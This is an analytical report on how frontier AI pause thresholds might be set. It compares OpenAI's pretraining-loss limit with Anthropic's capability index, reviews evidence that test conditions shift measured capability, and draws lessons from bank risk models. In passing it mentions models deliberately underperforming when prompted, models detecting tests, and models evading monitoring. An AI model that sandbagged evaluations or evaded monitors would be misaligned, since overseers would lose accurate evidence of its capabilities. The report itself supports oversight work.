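Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a test text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse the sign and average the results. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on, then

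loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token about a 37% chance (e⁻⁰·⁹⁹) and GPT-4 about 40% (e⁻⁰·⁹¹).

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, so they should compare their progress on it and use the result in shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought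 monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits and milestones would follow.

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is roughly where a model assigns the correct token a 50% probability. He does not know what those capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and better at detecting when someone is testing them.

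The best argument for a loss limit is that it could stop a model before anyone knew what the model could do. A capability threshold covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, such as a novice making a pathogen. Developers can also measure loss during a training run, before there is a finished model to steal or misuse.

But nobody knows how dangerous a model with a given loss would be. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, but the company learned this only after training it. If the companies had to choose between pause thresholds of 0.72 and 0.70, they would have little evidence about which was safe and would probably have to bargain.

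The choice of loss limit would affect timing less than it once did. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterward. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. At the new rate, moving the limit by 0.01 would change the date by only about three weeks.

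It is unclear whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later estimated the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how its researchers fitted the trend.

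OpenAI got considerable credit just for publishing the data. Pachocki acknowledged that doing so gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Zvi Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI and gathered other reactions in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company had shared more than Anthropic had. Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural metric for many kinds of limit and hoped other companies would follow. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, doubted that loss was exactly the right metric but preferred it to computing power alone, because companies now get much of their progress from using computing power more efficiently. Sam Altman connected the proposal to the White House accord, so loss is a likely candidate if the signatories' meetings produce a pause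 threshold.

### How a capability index works

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best-known public example is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, run by a research institute that tracks AI progress. The method resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

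score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, and rescaling C gives the index. In an invented example, a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an index of 130 should get 27% of it right, one at 140 should get 50%, and one at 150 should get 73%. Models don't all have to take the same tests, and researchers can add harder tests once models master the old ones.

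The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A rise from 130 to 140 may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150, and neither rise measures how much more harm a model could do.

The choice of benchmarks can decide whether a model crosses a limit. Suppose three equally weighted benchmarks, taken separately, would put a model's capability at 146, 144 and 130. Together they would put it at about 140, but without the third it would be at 145. A developer facing a limit of 141 would have a reason to keep the third benchmark, and could probably find a respectable argument for doing so.

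### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and loss an excellent research tool. He responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which matters for laws that rely on compute thresholds.

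The first of Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to a larger difference between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but index scores of 127 and 149. Epoch's frontier trend has been 16.6 points a year, so this 22-point gap represents about sixteen months of progress that a loss limit would have missed.

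Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can move the number by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme case. However capable it is, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A less extreme version would work nearly as well. If one token in a thousand contained a Z and the developer reduced the model's probability for those tokens to 10⁻⁴⁰, each would add about 92 to the sum, and the average loss would rise by about 0.09. A model with a loss of 0.80 would then score 0.89, though users would hardly notice the difference. An auditor who could see the individual probabilities would catch this immediately, but subtler tricks, such as training on less text of the kind in the test, would be harder to prove.

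The third objection is that if a limit stopped developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways its developers didn't intend. Lorica adds, from his reading of Anthropic's post, that companies could use the time to find better training methods, so progress might jump when the limit was lifted.

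Ivanov's study, published four days before Kaplan's reply, helps quantify the first objection. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated how their scores on Epoch's index depended on their release dates and their base models' loss. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models of this type, so progress was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a loss limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

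Ivanov is not sure the result would carry over, particularly under a real limit, because companies would move staff and computing power to work the limit didn't cover. That would probably make the slowdown smaller. He adds that halving the pace is better than doing nothing and might be the right amount. The finding does not justify rejecting a loss limit, but it is a good reason not to treat one as a halt.

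According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers, and keep cooperating with the outside evaluators who audit its work. Mowshowitz had complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan's post partly answered him, but oaoage reports no score at which any of these measures would require a halt, and without such cut-offs they are still far from a pause threshold.

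Some press coverage made the disagreement look sharper than it was. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, summarized Kaplan's position as that the brake would not work. Kaplan wrote that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks of loss, and that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. Pachocki had never proposed relying on loss alone.

### Four models and two limits

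The table shows how the two measures differ in practice, using OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's index scores for four OpenAI models, both from oaoage. It applies two invented limits, one requiring a company to stop when a model's loss falls to 0.89 and the other when its index reaches 141.

| Model | Loss | Index | Under a loss limit of 0.89 | Under an index limit of 141 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Continues | Continues |
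| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Continues | Stops |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Continues | Stops |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Stops | Continues |

GPT-4.5 was a very large model that OpenAI released without the reasoning training it gave to o1 and o3. It predicted text better than o3 but was much worse at solving problems. If the purpose is to stop the model that can do more today, the index is the more sensible measure here. The argument for the loss limit is that loss helps indicate what a developer could still build on a base model, which the index doesn't cover. OpenAI could later have trained GPT-4.5 to reason, and might have ended up with something stronger than o3.

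Using both measures would still require someone to decide how to combine them. Three of these four models would trigger a stop if crossing either limit were enough, but none would if a model had to cross both. Neither Pachocki's "other measurements" nor Kaplan's several indicators includes a rule for doing so, and a developer that could choose the rule would hardly need to influence the limits.

The measures also show different trends in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but METR found no corresponding break in Epoch's index or in an index of its own. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing out more reasoning before they answer. The benchmarks in these indices allow such reasoning, so scores can rise while loss barely changes. METR describes the note as an unfinished update, but the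 explanation fits the four models in the table. A regulator using loss would have thought that progress had changed dramatically in February, while one using an index would have seen the earlier trend continue.

### Who can check the numbers

OpenAI measures loss on part of its own private codebase. This makes technical sense because almost everything public ends up in training data. In *GPT 4.5*, a discussion of the model's development, OpenAI staff said that the internal codebase was still their best test because they knew it was not available elsewhere. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

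However, this means that no outsider can repeat the measurement, and no competitor can take the same test unless OpenAI shares its code. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. Code may be an unusual sample, too, since recent models have, according to Ord, had more training on it. Ivanov's results are reassuring on this point. He calculated loss separately on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, and his main finding changed little.

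Companies also divide text into tokens differently. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that two equally able models can therefore have very different losses. Davidmanheim applies the point to Anthropic, whose models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the log probabilities for the whole passage add up to −800 for each. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's loss is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,300, its model's loss is 0.62, which appears to be past the level that worries Pachocki.

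The simple solution to this problem is to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov made a correction of this kind before comparing his models, and he used only text that had appeared after all the models' training data ended. A public body could do the same by collecting new text every few months and requiring developers to run their base models on it under supervision. It would still need access to the base models, which companies rarely release, but it would no longer depend on a test that one of the companies owns.

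Anthropic's index has a similar weakness, because the company adds internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot run. Its score for o3 is 149, while Epoch's is 147.1, with a range from 145.3 to 148.5. The difference amounts to only about six weeks of progress on Epoch's trend, but it would determine whether o3 exceeded a limit of 148. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's scores with Epoch's for released models, but they have only Anthropic's figures for unreleased ones, which a limit on training would have to cover.

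METR's chart of the index, from its November review of Anthropic, shows how hard it is to check a trend under these conditions. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the chart in several ways and notes that METR could share almost none of the underlying data. The points fit a steady doubling in pace, but they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one. Only the doubling would meet Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

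Epoch's public index provides some independent support. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, found that Anthropic's released models had also improved about twice as fast on that index since late 2025. He compares this with a similar doubling at OpenAI in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and asks whether Anthropic was making the same change later. If so, Anthropic's index measured the acceleration correctly but gave little evidence of whether AI had caused it.

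### What each measure would cost its proposer

A loss limit near 0.70 could affect OpenAI within months. Its loss has recently been falling fast, and it has an unreleased model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on this measure. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR found the change less clear. Anthropic might well reach the limit first if loss were counted per token without correction, but Pachocki wanted a metric that the industry could track across companies, and an uncorrected count would not allow that.

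A limit based on index scores would probably affect Anthropic first. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI to lead Epoch's index. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model scores significantly higher than Fable 5.2, its best released model. A limit just above the scores of today's released models would therefore apply to Anthropic's next model.

So each company drew attention to a measure on which it was moving quickly, which would be surprising if it only wanted to slow its rival. Each may still have chosen its measure out of self-interest. A loss limit would leave OpenAI free to continue with reinforcement learning, where it had an early lead. Capability thresholds that reward good safeguards, which Amodei prefers, would suit Anthropic if it thinks its safeguards are the best. Neither company's published reasoning shows that it chose its measure to gain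 such an advantage, and both gave technical arguments that independent researchers take seriously.

A pause threshold's effect on each company depends more on the cut-off than on the measure, and neither company has committed to a cut-off. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate, lowering the limit from 0.70 to 0.60 would give OpenAI almost eight more months before reaching it.

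## Experiments: how much test conditions change a measured capability

The benchmark scores behind a capability index depend on how testers run the benchmarks. Since 2025, researchers have measured this by giving the same model the same tasks under different conditions. The score sometimes changes by tens of percentage points and sometimes hardly at all.

Before these experiments, in December 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed for improving a model after training, such as better prompts and software tools, improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The models they studied were much weaker than today's, so the recent experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect.

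### Computing budgets and repeated attempts

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much of the research on computing budgets, which testers usually set as a maximum number of tokens per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 on 398 tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 23,880 runs in all. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right.

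| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain from the raised budget | Further gain from ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
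| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

For the last column, the researchers divided the raised budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Results differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show, and twelve mathematics problems are too few for a precise figure.

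The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table starts from budgets of 7.3 and 16 million tokens, so it shows gains of about a point or less on the same benchmarks. A developer could therefore truthfully report either a small or a large benefit from more computing power.

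Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it was not. The relevant figure for a threshold depends on the threat scenario. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while a novice following laboratory advice may not find out for weeks. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was right, which is generous where the user cannot tell which answer is right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered most scores.

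Scores on cyberattack tests rise sharply with larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. A run with the 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's cyber suite would cost about $3,550. Cost would therefore be a weak reason for a frontier developer to test with a smaller budget.

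AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones did. A standard that fixed the budget at today's usual level would therefore become more lenient with each generation of models, even if no one lobbied to change it.

### Tools and prompts

A model working on a long task needs software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, manages its memory and determines when it stops. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the plan in advance, tested five models with three attempts per question, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs.

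The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault. Counting them as failures halves the difference to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the result. GPT-5.5's scores varied much less, by 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Opus 4.7 gained more from a structured scaffold on the harder questions than Anthropic's two smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

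*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office work in simulated workplaces, reports an even larger effect. Six models completed between 0% and 8% of the tasks with no guidance, and between 39% and 63% when given written instructions for the tools and a fuller prompt. The unguided condition was a very poor test, though, because in 39% to 65% of those runs the model stopped within three steps, often without discovering which tools it had.

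Comparisons between competent scaffolds show much smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But it changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, so an inefficient scaffold could still lower a score substantially if the token budget were tight.

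In February METR (2026) tested whether models perform better in their developers' own coding products than in METR's usual general-purpose scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and METR's scaffolds, and GPT-5 in both Codex and METR's scaffolds, on its suite of software tasks. Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of repeated resamples of the results, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

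Replacing a bad set-up with a decent one seems to raise scores a great deal, while improving a decent one usually raises them much less. Starace's result for Opus 4.7 is the main exception, since the weakest scaffold tested was the benchmark's standard one. An outside reviewer could easily spot a set-up as bare as the unguided one in *ClawsBench*. A developer that used a respectable default scaffold would be much harder to criticise, even if a different scaffold would have raised the score by 20 points.

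### Why a tester might choose weak conditions

Public institutes, academics and an independent researcher ran these experiments, which measured how test conditions affect a score. The experiments did not examine how companies choose those conditions, so they cannot show that a developer chose weak ones to avoid a threshold.

There are also innocent reasons for a weak test. AISI itself normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress in cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the limit understates what models can do but lets AISI compare them over time, and without it the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a result. Proof that a company chose a weak test in bad faith would therefore have to come from its internal records.

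AISI has found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, which is another reason a low score may understate what a model can do.

### Choosing among many results

A developer can also run a fair test many times and publish only the result it likes. The best evidence that companies do something like this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the Arena in one month before it released Llama 4.

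Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that users were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals' models.

How much private testing raises a score is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 versions, enough to win 64% of contests against an equally capable model. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 52%, and that it disappeared as new votes came in. It added that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

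The two sides' figures differ mostly because they count different things. With 3,000 votes, chance alone gives a score a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points, which is close to the operators' figure. To gain 100 points from 20 versions, the versions would have to differ by far more than chance. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, argues that such differences are real and that a benchmark is meant to find the best model. This is a good answer if the Arena measures quality, but the programmer Simon Willison points out that its voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, so a company may be selecting for style.

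LMArena said it would mark a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions at once, and would remove the mark after 2,000 new votes had come in. Its plans did not include the ban on withdrawing scores that Singh and colleagues had asked for.

Developers benefit from high scores on a leaderboard, but would benefit from low scores on an evaluation that could trigger a pause. The Arena study is therefore evidence of how much selection can change a score, but not of which way developers would push a dangerous-capability evaluation. Selection can lower a score as easily as raise it. Suppose a model can solve half of all tasks of some kind, and its developer tests it on 20 different samples of 50 tasks. The lowest score would be about 37% on average. On the Arena, new votes gradually correct a lucky score, but a company may run its own evaluation only once more before a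 release, or never.

Test results also depend on the version of the model. AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. A threshold that didn't specify a version would let the developer choose which one it applied to.

### Tasks, human baselines and small samples

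Some of the most influential choices, such as which tasks to include, are made before anyone runs a model. METR uses a suite of about 230 tasks to measure a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. In March METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways. It was about 12 hours on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes without those that METR had made public, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public tasks about AI research. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably genuine.

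The human completion times used in the measurement are just as uncertain. METR times people on many of its tasks and estimates the times for the rest. It found that one person's time is within a factor of about three of a task's true length in 80% of cases. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Most of the changes METR considered would reduce the figure, so a developer that wanted a shorter horizon could get one by making several defensible choices.

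METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a pause threshold were set anywhere between 2 and 20 hours, this estimate would not show clearly whether the model had crossed it, and the outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

The same problems are worse in studies of whether a model helps novices, because people are slower and more expensive to test than models. Trials that compare novices with and without a model need suitable control groups and enough participants to detect a meaningful effect, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

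A trial by the research group Active Site, published in 2026, shows how hard that is. In the summer of 2025, it randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks that modelled the production of a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the core series of tasks. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

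A developer could correctly cite this trial as showing no significant help, and a regulator could correctly reply that it does not rule out a model that more than doubles a novice's chances. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%.

The task and the comparison group both affect how much a model appears to help. So few people finish a long series of steps that a test may show no effect even if the model is useful. A single step is easier to measure but provides weaker evidence about a real attack. The model will appear to add less if the people working without it are skilled biology students or use a search engine with built-in AI.

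Such trials also take months, during which the models improve. Academic research in general lags behind the best models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 12,202 papers, found that researchers tested models a median of 10.45 points behind the best available on Epoch's capability index. At the index's recent trend of 16.6 points a year, that gap is about seven and a half months, not counting publication time. A regulator that relied on published research would be judging models that the companies had already replaced.

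### From a score to a delay

AISI has published both the effect of a larger token budget on its cyber test results and a rate of progress, so the budget's effect can be roughly converted into an equivalent period of progress. AISI measures an 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

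Suppose a government orders a halt when the horizon reaches 14 hours, without specifying a budget. A tester using 50 million tokens would call a halt now. A developer using 2.5 million would measure 2 hours and continue until its own measurement had grown sevenfold. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon measured with the smaller budget was doubling every 4.7 months. The delay would be

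log₂(14 ÷ 2) × 4.7 = 2.81 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

This is much longer than the 2.5 months that weak elicitation cost in the invented example, but it depends heavily on the assumed rate.

| Assumed doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.35 months | Invented: twice AISI's February rate | 6.6 months |
| 4.1 months | AISI's lowest estimate after leaving out any one model | 11.5 months |
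| 4.2 months | AISI's calculation from METR's software tasks | 11.8 months |
| 4.7 months | AISI's main estimate | 13.2 months |
| 8 months | AISI's earlier estimate, from November 2025 | 22.5 months |

The shorter delays are now more plausible. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than AISI's trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. It could not determine a precise rate.

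The calculation also assumes that progress is smooth and that nobody repeats the test with a larger budget. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite AISI described was 12 hours, and only six tasks took 8 hours or more. The result applies to the two budgets AISI picked, and no developer is known to have used the smaller one to stay below a threshold.

AISI also found that the horizon rose about 60% faster when it measured with 50 million tokens. If that continued, the full horizon would grow more than twentyfold while the developer's own measurement grew sevenfold, and the model could do tasks of about 300 hours by the time the halt came. This extrapolation goes far beyond anything AISI has tested, so it indicates only that the gap could widen while the developer waits.

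The same calculation would give almost no delay on METR's software tasks, because the larger budget barely changed the result. However, METR raised its budget only fourfold, while AISI raised its twentyfold.

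## Statistical studies from banking and car emissions

Experiments can show how much test conditions change a score, but not whether a company with money at stake will choose the conditions that favor it. Economists have measured this in two older industries. Large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and carmakers pay the laboratories that measure their cars' fuel use. In both cases a high figure costs the company money, and researchers could later compare the figure with the actual outcome.

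### How Basel II rewarded a low estimate of risk

A bank funds its loans partly with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Regulators set a minimum because a bank with too little capital can collapse and leave others to cover its losses. Banks usually want to hold less, since the same capital can then support more lending.

The international rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. Its 1988 accord required the same capital for almost every company loan, 8% of the amount, whether the borrower was solid or shaky. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, gave banks a choice. They could keep fixed weights (the standard approach), or they could use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula converts this probability into a risk weight, and

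capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

For a typical German borrower with an estimated default probability of 0.38%, the risk weight is 65%, so an unsecured loan of €100 million requires about €5.2 million of capital. If the bank's estimate were 0.54%, the risk weight would be 76% and the required capital €6.1 million. The risk weight rises fastest at low default probabilities, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital on loans to the safest borrowers.

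Large banks had lobbied for internal models in the 1990s, but the Committee wrote the formula and set the 8%. The banks controlled the models and their inputs, and supervisors had to approve each model. A law that set an AI threshold publicly and left the testing to developers would divide the work in much the same way.

### German loans under two regimes

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's loan register to test whether banks' estimates were accurate. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 of the largest adopted internal models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years, and only after a bank had used a model internally for at least three years. So for several years, the same bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but were only reported to the supervisor for others.

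| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate had no effect on capital | Estimate determined capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly observations | 59,000 | 237,985 |
| Predicted default rate | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Banks slightly overpredicted defaults when the estimates had no effect on capital, but underpredicted them when a low estimate saved money. The underprediction occurred in all five years, through both a recession and a recovery, so bad luck in one year cannot explain it.

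The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed in the same year from two of these banks, one whose estimate determined capital and one whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default, but the estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower.

Three other findings make an honest mistake less likely. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower default probabilities than other banks did for the same company in the same year. The understatement was largest for the safest-looking loans, where it saved the most capital. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. This last finding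 is the weakest of the three, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment schedules and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 observations.

Banks understated defaults mainly on new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Banks did not simply lower their estimates when a portfolio moved to the new regime, a change that a supervisor would have noticed. Loan officers enter some subjective information into the models, such as the quality of a firm's management, and Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavorable information.

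They calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This estimate is rough and depends on defaults in 2008–2012 being a fair guide to the long run.

Behn and colleagues consider several explanations besides fraud, and they do not accuse the banks of it. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will offer it the best terms and win its business, so new loans would look too safe even if every model were right on average. But this would not explain the higher interest rates. Supervisors may also have been naive rather than captured, since they checked hundreds of models one at a time and did not see interest rates. The study cannot settle which it was, but it does show that official approval of every model did not prevent a large bias.

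### Fifteen banks and the same borrowers

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower. American regulators collect each large bank's risk estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. The data cover 15 banks, 14,870 loans and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

On average, the most optimistic bank in a syndicate reported default probabilities 25% below the syndicate's median, and the most cautious bank reported probabilities 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with default probabilities 0.07 points lower, and across whole portfolios the gap between banks with weak and strong capital reached about one point. A gap that large could change the risk-weighted amount of a typical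 loan by a third.

The pattern was stronger for large loans, where a lower estimate saves more, and for private companies, which outsiders know less about. It also persisted when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it does not merely reflect some banks' greater appetite for risk. They compared the banks' estimates with each other, not with later defaults, so they cannot say which bank was right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital.

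Banks' estimates can also differ for honest reasons. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link these differences to the banks' credit models and private information as well as to their incentives. A single low estimate therefore proves little about bias, and the evidence for it comes from how estimates vary with what each bank stands to gain.

### Limits on internal models and the banks' defence

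The Basel Committee restricted banks' internal models in December 2017. According to its *Basel III* (2017), many people had lost faith in the capital ratios banks reported at the peak of the financial crisis. The reforms set minimum values for some estimates and banned internal models for some kinds of asset. They also introduced an output floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets under its own models may be no lower than 72.5% of the figure under the standard approach, according to BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

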